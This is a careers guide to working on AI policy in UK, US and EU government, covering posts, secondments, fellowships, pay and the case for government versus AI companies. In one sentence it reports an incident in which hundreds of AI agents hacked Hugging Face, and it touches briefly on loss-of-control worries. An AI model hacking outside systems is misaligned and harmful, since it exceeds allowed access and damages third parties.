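# Careers in government AI policy and how secondments to the civil service work

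## Where governments make AI policy and what kinds of post they offer

Government AI policy covers decisions about what a state requires of AI companies, what it funds and buys, and what it tries to agree with other states. Ministers and elected politicians make the biggest decisions, but far more people work to prepare decisions and carry them out. They are permanent officials, political advisers, legislative staff, and outsiders who join for a year or two on a fellowship or on loan from another employer. Some seek this work because they believe advanced AI could do very great harm and that governments can make that harm less likely.

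The most familiar of their worries is misuse, in which a criminal or a hostile state uses an AI system to break into networks or to help design a weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and the developers cannot easily stop them. A large-scale accident can happen without either, if a system fails while a bank or a power grid depends on it.

There is already concrete evidence of AI misuse. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Loss of control over AI is still a forecast. Burnham also read to the committee from the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security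 Institute* (2026), by de Zoete and Burnikell, who direct the government's AI testing body. They wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that AI's abilities could outgrow people's capacity to oversee it, but called themselves "highly uncertain" about this. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems.

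Governments can act on these risks in several ways, and different offices are responsible for each. Legislatures pass laws, such as the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under security rules and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Government scientists test models for dangerous abilities, ideally before release. Export controls limit which countries can buy the chips that developers need for training. Because governments are large customers, they can also write safety conditions into their contracts. The number of testers depends on budgets. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office put new money at £500 million, which also has to pay for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Governments also use diplomacy. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group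 of large economies in 2027 and wants to use it to secure a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

### The United Kingdom

Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in his first week in office, so guides from before July 2026 are out of date on where British AI policy is made. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute move to the centre of government. Science and emerging technology go to the business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and online safety and the Government Digital Service go to the culture department.

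At the centre of government, the AI Taskforce is part of the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new body that houses Number 10 and the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the Prime Minister directly. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs the Taskforce and reports straight to the Prime Minister, as the Cabinet Office announced in *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it politically and attends Cabinet. The official who runs it is Ollie Ilott, a director general, which is one rank below the head of a department. Civil Service World reported his appointment in August in *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

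The Taskforce's published remit is mostly about growth and better public services. People concerned about catastrophic risk will find more relevant work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies what advanced models can do and tests ways to make them safer. It has more than 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and priority access to leading models. AISI is a research body, not a regulator. When Burnham announced four "guardrails" for AI in November, he asked companies to be open with the institute and offered them its help with evaluations, but did not require them to accept that help.

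The July announcements moved responsibility for the institute to the centre of government, but at the end of November its website still described it as part of DSIT. Applicants should ask which department will issue their contract, since pay bands and transfer rights can depend on it.

Burnham has also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. That should help with a problem critics immediately saw in his reorganisation. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reported fears that it had spread AI policy too widely for anyone to take control of it. Rachel Coldicutt, a technology consultant, told Ball that people in tech policy would now need to talk to three times as many colleagues. Another consultant no longer expected to get anything done before September or October. Reorganisations are a drawback of this career, especially for someone on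 a one-year placement.

Parliament does not make its own AI policy as Congress can, because the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable for legislation. Parliamentary committees question ministers and publish reports. In September, for instance, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee held a session on the end of DSIT, *Machinery of government changes* (2026), where it took evidence from the president of the Royal Society and the executive director of the Institute for Government, a think tank.

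### The United States

Power over AI in Washington lies with the White House, the departments under it, and Congress. The fullest guide for job seekers is *AI policy in the US government*, by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. It identifies the White House offices most directly involved in AI. The Office of Science and Technology Policy advises the president on science. The Office of Management and Budget oversees agencies' spending and regulations, and has greatly influenced how the government buys and uses AI. The National Security Council coordinates security policy between agencies.

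Since the autumn of 2026, a Trump administration task force called the Super Intelligence Force has spanned all of these. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, with 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. That deadline falls in mid-February 2027. Putting an intelligence chief in charge suggests that the administration sees frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, largely as a security matter.

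Commerce is the most important department for AI policy because it contains two very different bodies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards, which are mostly optional. In 2025 Commerce turned NIST's AI safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models by agreement with their developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security administers legally binding export controls on chips. Someone choosing between the two would lean towards NIST to understand models or the bureau to apply binding rules.

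Congress writes statutes and controls federal spending. The Senate Commerce Committee handles AI research and industry standards, while the House Science Committee has jurisdiction over NIST and the White House science office. 80,000 Hours also recommends the appropriations committees, which set agency budgets but tend to be overlooked by people interested in AI. State governments are another option. They move faster and there is less competition for jobs, but a federal law could override what they do.

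### The European Union

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Unlike AISI and NIST, it is backed by a statute that obliges developers to answer it. The Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office employs lawyers, policy officials and technical specialists, and national governments can lend it staff.

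### The kinds of post

A civil servant is a permanent or fixed-term official who serves whichever government is in office. UK departments fill most of these posts through fair and open competition, meaning they advertise them and appoint on merit. Senior posts can pay well by public-sector standards. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* (2026) covered a job promoting the use of AI across departments. "AI" in a government job title often has little to do with risk, as in this case.

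The governing party's leadership chooses political appointees, who normally leave when it does. In the US, appointees both run agencies and advise the people who run them, and 80,000 Hours rates their posts as generally more influential than civil service ones because appointees set direction. The nearest British equivalent is the special adviser, who gives ministers political advice that impartial officials cannot give, but may not authorise public spending or manage permanent civil servants.

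Legislative staffers work for lawmakers. In Congress, personal staff serve one member and handle everything that reaches the office, from voters' problems to press. Committee staff specialise and do more of the drafting of bills.

A fellow joins government through a programme that selects people, often trains them, and places them in a government office for a set period. A secondee moves temporarily to a government body (the host) while remaining an employee of their original organisation (the home employer). The host and home employer negotiate who reimburses whom. Some fellowships are legally secondments.

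Part-time advisers keep one or more other jobs. Jade Leung, for example, moved into this kind of role from a full-time one. Until the end of September 2026, Leung was both the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) lists Leung's next roles as vice-chair of AISI, security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. In the US, many part-time advisers are special government employees. Agencies appoint them to serve no more than 130 days in any 365, and they work under lighter ethics rules.

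The table gives the usual case for each post. Individual contracts differ, most of all for fellows and secondees.

| Post | Who employs | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Usual length | Decides or advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil servant | Department or agency | Department or agency | Department or agency, for most posts only through a formal procedure | Open-ended or fixed term | Decides within delegated limits; otherwise advises and carries out |
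| Political appointee (US) | Federal agency or White House | Federal government | President, or an agency head on the president's behalf | Until the administration ends, often less | Senior appointees decide; junior ones advise |
| Special adviser (UK) | The Crown, as a temporary civil servant | Minister's department | Appointing minister or Prime Minister | Until the minister leaves office | Advises |
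| Legislative staffer | Lawmaker, committee or chamber | Legislature | Lawmaker, committee chair or chamber | Often tied to one lawmaker or majority | Advises and drafts; lawmakers vote |
| Fellow | Programme or host | Programme, outside funder or host | Employer; host can end the placement | One or two years | Mostly advises and drafts |
| Secondee | Home employer | Home employer, sometimes with repayment by the host | Home employer; host can end the placement | Several months to two years, longer in some EU placements | Depends on the terms; usually advises |
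| Part-time adviser | Host, or nobody | Host, or unpaid | Host | A set number of days or a renewable term | Advises |

The last column is easy to misread, because an adviser whom the minister trusts can have more influence than an official with delegated powers over something minor. 80,000 Hours similarly notes that busy politicians often defer to junior staff on technical subjects.

### One decision, from proposal to enforcement

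The American attempt to test AI models before release shows where each kind of post is involved. It began with an executive order on 2 June 2026, an instruction from the president to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress. The order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before they go on sale, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). It also includes measures on cybersecurity and cybercrime, according to *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the scheme is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch.

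Political appointees dominate this first stage. They argue over whether to issue an order, which agency will lead, and whether companies must comply. In London, a special adviser would take part in the same arguments, and a minister would decide.

An order like this leaves most of the substance to be settled later, including which models count, what the testers look for and who sees the results. The administration finished a framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but had still not published the text as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the tests were any good. Settling these details normally falls to civil servants, and it is where a technical secondee or fellow has most to offer, because an official who has never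 run an evaluation will struggle to say whether 30 days is long enough for one.

Some outside experts advise the government part-time, and their reports can warn decision-makers of a danger but cannot make them act. At its first official meeting, the task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel that draws on such experts. Gold lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

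Meanwhile, the administration was negotiating with the companies directly. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with four commitments but no deadlines. Deadlines followed on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls, and by 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The controls should stop models from getting into digital systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Appointees, led by the task force's chair, again handled the talks.

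The administration would need Congress to pass a law to make testing compulsory and lasting. Committee staff would draft the bill, decide with their members which agency gets the power, and negotiate changes to win votes. Staff on the appropriations committees would help decide whether that agency had the money to hire testers. If the bill passed, civil servants would turn it into detailed regulations, and government lawyers would act against companies that broke them.

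That final stage hardly exists in Washington for now. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline, and a company that turned a tester away would be breaking a promise rather than a law. In Brussels, the same refusal could start a formal case. An expert seconded from a national government might examine the model, an AI Office lawyer would prepare the case, and the Commission would decide on the fine.

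## Choosing between government, an AI company and an independent organisation

People who want to make advanced AI less dangerous mostly work in government, at a frontier AI company or at an independent organisation. Those at AI companies are often on teams that test models or try to make them safer. Independent organisations include think tanks that propose policies, evaluators that test models, and auditors that check whether companies keep their commitments.

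Few people in this field stay in one type of organisation for a whole career. Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then became chief scientist of AISI, the British government's AI testing institute. By the time 80,000 Hours interviewed him in 2026, he had co-founded Resolution, an organisation that studies how to keep AI systems much smarter than people under control. So the choice is usually about the next two or three years, and it makes sense to base it on where a person would contribute most in that time.

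| | Government | Frontier AI company | Independent organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power over outcomes | Can bind every company, where a law exists | Can change one company's models directly | Can persuade and expose, but not compel |
| Unreleased models and inside information | By agreement in London and Washington, by law in Brussels | Closest of all | Whatever companies agree to share |
| Freedom to speak | Officials need permission and must stay out of party politics | Depends on the contract and the company's culture | Widest, except on material received in confidence |
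| Speed | Slow, with sudden openings | Fast | Quick to publish, slow to have an effect |
| Pay | Usually lowest, with exceptions for scarce specialists | Highest, much of it in shares | Depends on funders, usually below the companies |
| Job security | Good for permanent UK officials, poor for US appointees and legislative staff | Depends on the company's fortunes and priorities | Depends on grants and contracts |
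| Later options | Think tanks, contractors and companies, subject to exit rules | All three sectors, once any shares are dealt with | Government and companies |

### The case for government

A government can make a rule that applies to every company at once, whereas a safety team at OpenAI can change what OpenAI does but has to hope that Google and Anthropic will do the same. Irving left industry for this reason. He told TIME in 2024 that even companies wanting to put safety ahead of economic pressure "are not in a position where that's easy to do". His *Why I joined AISI* describes coordination as important and under-resourced, and encourages other technical people to follow him.

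Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down would risk breaking antitrust law, as Joe Benton points out in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Someone in government would have to give them legal protection. Benton left Anthropic in August 2026 for METR, an independent evaluator.

One objection is that governments have barely used this authority. Voluntary testing proved weak in September, when the White House asked companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI got its access back after 17 days, and note that only legislation could give it a right to see models.

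That episode makes working at AISI look less attractive and working in Washington more so, because a request from the White House was enough to interrupt an allied government's access to the world's most advanced models. 80,000 Hours says the US federal government is probably the world's most consequential AI regulator, because it has jurisdiction over the leading developers and important parts of the chip supply chain. British and European officials can still do a lot, particularly by producing evidence that Washington lacks, but they have less bargaining power.

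The second argument for government is that carrying out a policy is often harder than thinking of it. There are many proposals for AI regulation, but fewer people who can write a definition that survives a legal challenge or get two agencies to agree on who runs a test. 80,000 Hours uses the American opioid crisis to show how a popular policy can miss its target. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, mostly aimed at prescription drugs, but deaths kept rising through 2022 because illegally made fentanyl had become the main problem. AI changes faster than drug markets, so a rule written around this year's models could go out of date in the same way.

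This supports hiring people who understand the technology, but it does not show that any one of them will be listened to. Officials work on what ministers or appointees want done, and most of their colleagues will have priorities other than catastrophic risk. Timing also matters. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, does not expect sufficient regulation to arrive in time, even though AI companies ask for it. For someone who agrees, a government post makes sense only if it could affect decisions soon, as a technical role on an existing testing programme might.

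### How policy work can do harm

Government's wide reach is a reason to work there, but it also makes mistakes more harmful. 80,000 Hours considers the risk of accidental harm higher in government than on most other paths in AI governance, and notes that a bad policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report or company practice.

Policy work risks making AI safety look partisan. If a congressional aide gets a strong bill introduced by attacking the other party, that party may oppose anything similar for years. Policy can also suppress very beneficial technology, for instance if a rule meant for the largest models also covers medical software.

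False reassurance is probably the easiest of these harms to cause without noticing. Voters will feel safer if a minister says that government scientists test new models, whether or not the scientists had enough time or the power to stop anything. Government evaluators therefore have to care about how ministers describe the results as well as whether the results are right. An official who cannot publicly correct an overstatement can at least put the limits of the test in the first paragraph of the briefing.

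80,000 Hours advises people to rule out actions that could do a lot of harm, learn from experienced people in the field, and take on projects that match their abilities. This advice is sensible but general. A more practical safeguard is to show a draft policy to someone who will have to obey it and someone who opposes it, before it becomes hard to change.

Preventing harm is also a large part of what good officials do. Most of the mid-level and senior federal employees interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) could name a time when they had made a big difference. They said they had more often stopped an unintentionally harmful policy than made something remarkable happen. The interviewers could not check these stories, and people tend to remember their successes. Still, anyone who needs to see visible results may find this work frustrating, because people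 rarely notice a harmful policy that never took effect.

### Is a junior civil service job a good start?

80,000 Hours generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job in the United States as a first step towards influencing AI policy, because it usually takes a long time to reach a senior post from there. The organisation makes an exception for people who are already fairly senior or who bring substantial experience from outside.

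Its older guide roughly estimated the odds of reaching the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career officials. If only employees in Washington could be promoted to it, the average employee would spend about 6 per cent of a career there, or less than two and a half years out of 40, and most would never reach it. The guide said its own readers could expect to do better than average. Even so, someone who expects the critical decisions on AI within a few years cannot plan on influencing them through a promotion in the 2040s.

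The same organisation's point that politicians often defer to junior staff is consistent with its advice, because junior staff's influence depends on how closely they work with the decision-maker. A 26-year-old who advises a senator on AI may be the only person in the office who has read the bill closely, while a new analyst four levels below an agency head is much less likely to be asked for a view. Before accepting a job, it is useful to find out who reads the work and how many people can rewrite it first.

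The warning is about the United States and applies less well to AISI, which recruits researchers at several levels straight into technical work. A junior scientist there can test a frontier model in the first year. The warning applies better to an ordinary policy post in a British department, although civil servants also learn how decisions get made, which outsiders often struggle to do.

### The case for working at an AI company

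AI companies make the most dangerous systems and see them first. Their staff decide what to train a model to do, which tests to run, and what to tell managers when a test goes badly. *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) cites a November Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models, which almost nobody outside the companies had seen, could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and even whether to train new ones.

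Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who moved from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, gives the fullest argument for joining an AI company. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes his plan to help design the document that sets out how Anthropic's model, Claude, should behave. He argues that companies are unusually well placed to set an example in how they test for danger, to publish credible evidence of it, and to support regulation. He also thinks that even if governments succeeded in slowing AI down, someone would still need to use the extra time to work out how to make the systems safe.

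Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that AI will destroy humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He thinks, though he is not certain, that Anthropic does more good than harm. He also argues that a person can do good at an organisation that does harm overall.

That last step is reasonable if the person can say concretely what they will change. This is fairly easy for someone working on how a model behaves, but harder for someone whose safety work mainly removes the last obstacle to selling a more powerful model.

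Carlsmith takes several other objections seriously. An employee's views may drift towards those of colleagues, and owning shares gives them a financial reason to want the company to do well. Outsiders may also take the decision to work there as a sign that the company is trustworthy. He negotiated his freedom to publish before joining. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his own work there, but he can write about other AI topics if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. Anyone considering a company job should ask for terms like these before signing, when they are easiest to get.

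### The argument over leaving, 2026

The debate about company jobs became much more public on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His job was to make models more capable, so no safety team lost a member when he left. He wrote that the companies were racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not dismiss it as fake.

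Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He stayed at Anthropic and credited it with real effort, but said it still had no plan for aligning AI far more capable than people and was not clearly on course to find one. Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this resignation differed from earlier ones because other senior staff also endorsed the warning.

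*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk rose sharply over the following days, partly because company leaders were calling for a slowdown. The people who left and the people who stayed therefore agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about whether an insider could still do anything useful with them.

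Benton, who had worked under Hubinger, thought he could do more outside an AI company. He argues that as long as only the companies can examine frontier AI, politicians will not be willing to restrain it, and a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wants independent bodies to show that outside checks are possible, and companies to face stricter rules on reporting accidents and near misses.

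On 8 October Bengio made the request general in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), which addressed researchers he had trained and others who had built on his work. He accepted that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough, and asked their staff to consider whether they wanted to be part of that race. Bengio has an interest in their answer because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit building AI that is meant to be safe by design, and he wrote that organisations like it lack time and "people like you". Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, so he was at least offering people another place to work.

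New York magazine interviewed eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the Chinese blog 不懂经 (2026) summarised their reasons for leaving in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*. Some feared losing control of the technology, some objected to military work, and some thought they could study job losses better from outside. Most had known about the dangers when they joined, but had since lost trust in the people running the companies, who in some accounts listened carefully, promised to act and then did nothing.

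Irving holds a similar position to Bengio's, but more because of where researchers are useful. He thinks each additional alignment researcher at a company now achieves less than the one before, and that more of them should move to governments or nonprofits. Government posts offer national security information and direct access to policymakers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said the right time to slow AI development was "now", and that agreement among fewer than ten people could be enough to do it. If he is right, an adviser to one of those people matters more than another good researcher at a company.

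Irving's explanation of optimism at AI companies also gives a reason for caution about mass departures. He thinks people at the companies are more confident than he is that good behaviour in today's models will carry over to much more capable ones. He attributes this partly to "evaporative cooling", in which sceptics leave and those who remain are more optimistic on average. A successful campaign for safety-minded staff to quit would speed this up, leaving fewer people who would want to wait when a test result was ambiguous.

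How much this matters depends on whether worried staff change decisions. Some evidence suggests they can. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September after internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Someone had to design those tests and report the results. In October, Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) described elite researchers leading a revolt at their own companies. However, a company that shelves one model can still release the next, and outsiders have no way to make it hold back.

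Staying at an AI company is easiest to justify for someone who can name a training run or release that their work changed. Someone who has spent two years raising concerns without changing anything has good reason to take Bengio's advice. So does someone in Coxon's old position, because skill at making models more capable does not obviously make the models safer.

### The case for independence

Independent organisations can say that a model is unsafe without permission from a minister or a company's lawyers. They can also move quickly. In August, METR published an investigation into an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A government inquiry would have taken longer, and few people would have trusted OpenAI's account alone.

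Some research is also better done outside AI companies. Companies mostly learn about future systems by studying the newest model they have. Resolution instead uses mathematics and small experiments to look for problems that may only appear once models are much more capable than people. This work needs good researchers but not always access to a secret model.

Independent organisations can still depend on AI companies. An evaluator usually needs a company's consent to test its unreleased models, and the company can withdraw that consent. An auditor paid by the companies it audits has a reason not to upset them. This conflict of interest will matter more as the companies that signed the White House accord hire their auditors. Anyone considering a job at an auditor or evaluator may want to ask who pays it, who can stop publication, and what happened the last time a client disliked a finding.

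The difficulty with think tanks is different. As 80,000 Hours points out, a proposal only matters if somebody in government takes it up, and an analyst can spend a year on an excellent licensing scheme that no official has time to read. The work is still good preparation for government because it builds expertise and contacts. Many American officials spend time at think tanks or government contractors when their party is out of power.

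### How much difference would one person make?

Taking even an important job adds little if the next candidate would do it almost as well. This replaceability argument can change the ranking of the three sectors.

To put it into numbers, call the value of a year's work in the post *V*. Let *p* be the chance that the post would otherwise stay empty for the year, and *r* the share of the work's value that the next candidate would produce. The person's added value is then:

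*V* × [1 − (1 − *p*) × *r*]

Every input in the table below is an assumption, chosen to show how the calculation works. The units are arbitrary.

| Post | *V* | Chance it stays empty (*p*) | Next candidate's share (*r*) | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety researcher | 100 | 5% | 90% | 14.5 |
| Technical specialist in government | 60 | 30% | 50% | 39 |
| Researcher at an independent evaluator | 80 | 15% | 75% | 29 |

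With these inputs, the government post comes first even though its work is worth the least, because few other people could do it. The company post would have to be worth about 270 units to match it, but it might be worth far more than that if it came with a real say over whether to release a dangerous model.

The government figure depends heavily on the shortage of candidates. If the government post attracted as many strong applicants as the company post, its added value would fall from 39 to 8.7. Specialists still seem to be scarce. In an advert for a post managing pay, AISI describes the people it needs as "globally scarce talent" and lists paying and keeping them among its leaders' top priorities. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing a lot of technical talent into government despite lower salaries. A strong researcher may therefore be easier to replace at AISI than in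 a department that has never hired one.

The formula also leaves out what the unsuccessful candidate does next. If the runner-up for the company job goes to an evaluator instead and adds 20 units there, the company post's figure rises to 33.5, because taking the post freed the runner-up to do that work. Similarly, when someone leaves a company, the company may replace them with a good researcher from a nonprofit, which then loses that person's work.

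People who stay at AI companies often defend themselves by arguing that someone else would do their job if they left. Benton describes former colleagues who feel trapped because they believe they may contribute to enormous harm if they continue, but that less conscientious people will take over if they stop. The argument has some force, but it has to apply to the good they do as well as the harm. A replacement who would do 90 per cent of the damage might also do 90 per cent of the safety work. To justify staying, an employee has to explain why the next person would be worse in some way that matters, such as being less willing to report a bad result.

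The calculation also assumes that one person is deciding alone, whereas Bengio was writing to many people at once. A company can probably replace one alignment researcher with somebody nearly as good, but it would struggle to replace 40. If the share *r* fell from 90 to 50 per cent, the loss from each departure in the example would rise from 14.5 to 52.5. That would be bad for the public if the researchers were making dangerous systems safer, but good if they were mainly helping the company release models sooner, because the company would slow down.

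### What each choice pays

Most technical people take a large pay cut when they join a government, but the size of the cut varies much more than the usual comparison between public and private salaries suggests.

AISI has advertised research scientist posts at three levels, with pay from £85,000 to £135,000. Pay at each level combines an ordinary civil service salary with a technical allowance.

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
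|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |

The allowance makes up roughly half of the total. Without it, a Level 4 scientist would earn less than the £44,620 that AISI offered for the post managing its pay policy, so anyone who might later move to another department has reason to check whether they would keep it. According to the advert, new entrants should expect the bottom of the range for their level, so a Level 4 scientist is unlikely to start on £95,000.

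The employer also contributes 28.97 per cent towards a defined benefit pension, which pays a guaranteed income based on earnings and length of service. The advert puts this contribution at £24,624 on a salary of £85,000, so it seems to be calculated on the allowance as well as base pay. At £135,000 the same rate would give about £39,100. The contribution is not take-home pay, and someone who leaves after 18 months should check the scheme's rules before counting it at full value.

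The next table compares this with two American jobs, assuming an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound. The federal range is approximate and applies to an experienced specialist in Washington on the standard pay scale. The company package is invented for illustration, since packages differ widely and job adverts seldom include the value of the shares.

| Post | Yearly cash pay | Other pay |
|---|---|---|
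| AISI research scientist | $110,500–$175,500 | Employer pension contribution of 28.97% |
| US federal scientist (approximate) | $120,000–$197,000 | Federal pension and savings scheme |
| Company researcher (assumed) | $350,000 | Shares worth $350,000 a year on paper |

On these assumptions, a company researcher who moves to the top of AISI's range gives up about $175,000 a year in cash, or about $525,000 if the shares keep their value. Even if the shares become worthless, the company job pays twice as much. For a junior researcher, the cash gap could be much smaller, and a Level 4 salary compares well with most academic jobs.

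Leaving a company early can mean giving up shares, because companies usually hand them over in stages. If the shares in the example came as a single grant of $1.4 million spread over four years, someone who left after one year would give up $1.05 million on paper. 不懂经 notes that companies may also let departing staff keep shares they have already earned only if they sign a promise not to criticise the company. Anyone who expects to move into government should read those terms before accepting the company job. Keeping the shares may also create a legal conflict of interest later.

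Carlsmith planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave Anthropic and to see its shares lose value. In a discussion of his announcement, one commenter preferred that he take no shares, because he might later need to be visibly free of financial conflicts. Someone also pointed out there that a warning can carry more weight when it costs the speaker money. In government, avoiding financial conflicts usually matters more, because an official who owns shares in a company may have to stay out of decisions about it, however sincere the warning.

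A secondment can reduce the financial loss, because the home employer may keep paying the person's normal salary. This lets people who could not afford to resign work in government for a short time. It also means that someone other than the government is paying them, so they should know what the home employer expects in return.

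## Getting a job in the US government

Someone with no government experience can enter the US government by applying for a job or winning a fellowship. 80,000 Hours rates fellowships among the best ways into policy work. A congressional office may not be able to afford a machine-learning engineer, or know how to judge one, but it can take a fellow at no cost and see how useful that person is. But the best-known programmes take a few dozen people a year at most, and some programmes still listed in careers guides have closed.

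### Placement fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, runs the fellowship most closely aimed at AI policy. It pays people to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks, and the host directs their work. Some critics object to donors paying the salaries of people who help make policy, but the fellowship appeals to hosts that can't afford to hire because it gives them an expert for free.

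Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists the fellowship's terms for 2027. Junior fellows usually have less than three years' work experience and no PhD. They earn $78,000 a year and spend six months at a think tank, because Horizon does not place them in government. Fellows have a PhD or at least three years' relevant experience, and earn $130,000 for a 12-month term that Horizon may renew. Horizon added a senior level this year for people with about 12 years' experience, who earn $190,000 or more. Everyone also gets $17,000 towards benefits such as health insurance.

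Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews and do a short paid work test, and Horizon checks their references. Applications for 2027 closed on 30 August, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November. The new fellows will train part-time from January to March while keeping their jobs or studies, look for a host in April and May, and start their placements in the summer. Nearly all of them can expect to find a host, so the competition is mainly for the fellowship. According to Horizon's job advert for a *Senior Program Associate*, more than 80 fellows had taken up full-time placements between 2022 and early 2026, and Horizon was then preparing another 35.

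Horizon also recruited in July 2026 for a faster programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places experienced people in executive branch offices working on AI security. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists salaries of $170,000 to more than $200,000 for people with roughly two to six years' experience, and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. An engineer with five years' experience could therefore earn at least $40,000 more than on the main fellowship. Applications closed on 22 July. A later round is possible, but Horizon has not announced one, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

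TechCongress, another nonprofit, places technologists only in Congress. Its *Application & Fellowship Resources* page lists two levels of fellowship: early-career, for people with two to six years' experience, and senior, for people with at least eight. People with seven years can apply at both levels. Years of graduate study count as experience, but internships do not. *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship* lists the senior stipend as $96,750, about a quarter less than Horizon pays people with much less experience.

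TechCongress applicants write two essays and a technology policy memo. Reviewers score these without seeing names, then invite the best candidates to a 20-minute interview. Some of those candidates then have a second interview, which lasts 45 minutes. Khan writes in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that applicants may use AI for help, but that reviewers notice when it has written large parts of an essay. The process takes eight to ten weeks.

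New TechCongress fellows spend three weeks learning how Congress works and the next three looking for an office to work in. They do not always get the subject they wanted. Victoria Houed applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House (QOSHE, *Trading startups for statutes*, 2026). TechCongress placed 15 people in January 2026 and has placed nearly 140 since 2015. Applications for January 2027 have closed, and the next round opens in summer 2027 for a January 2028 start.

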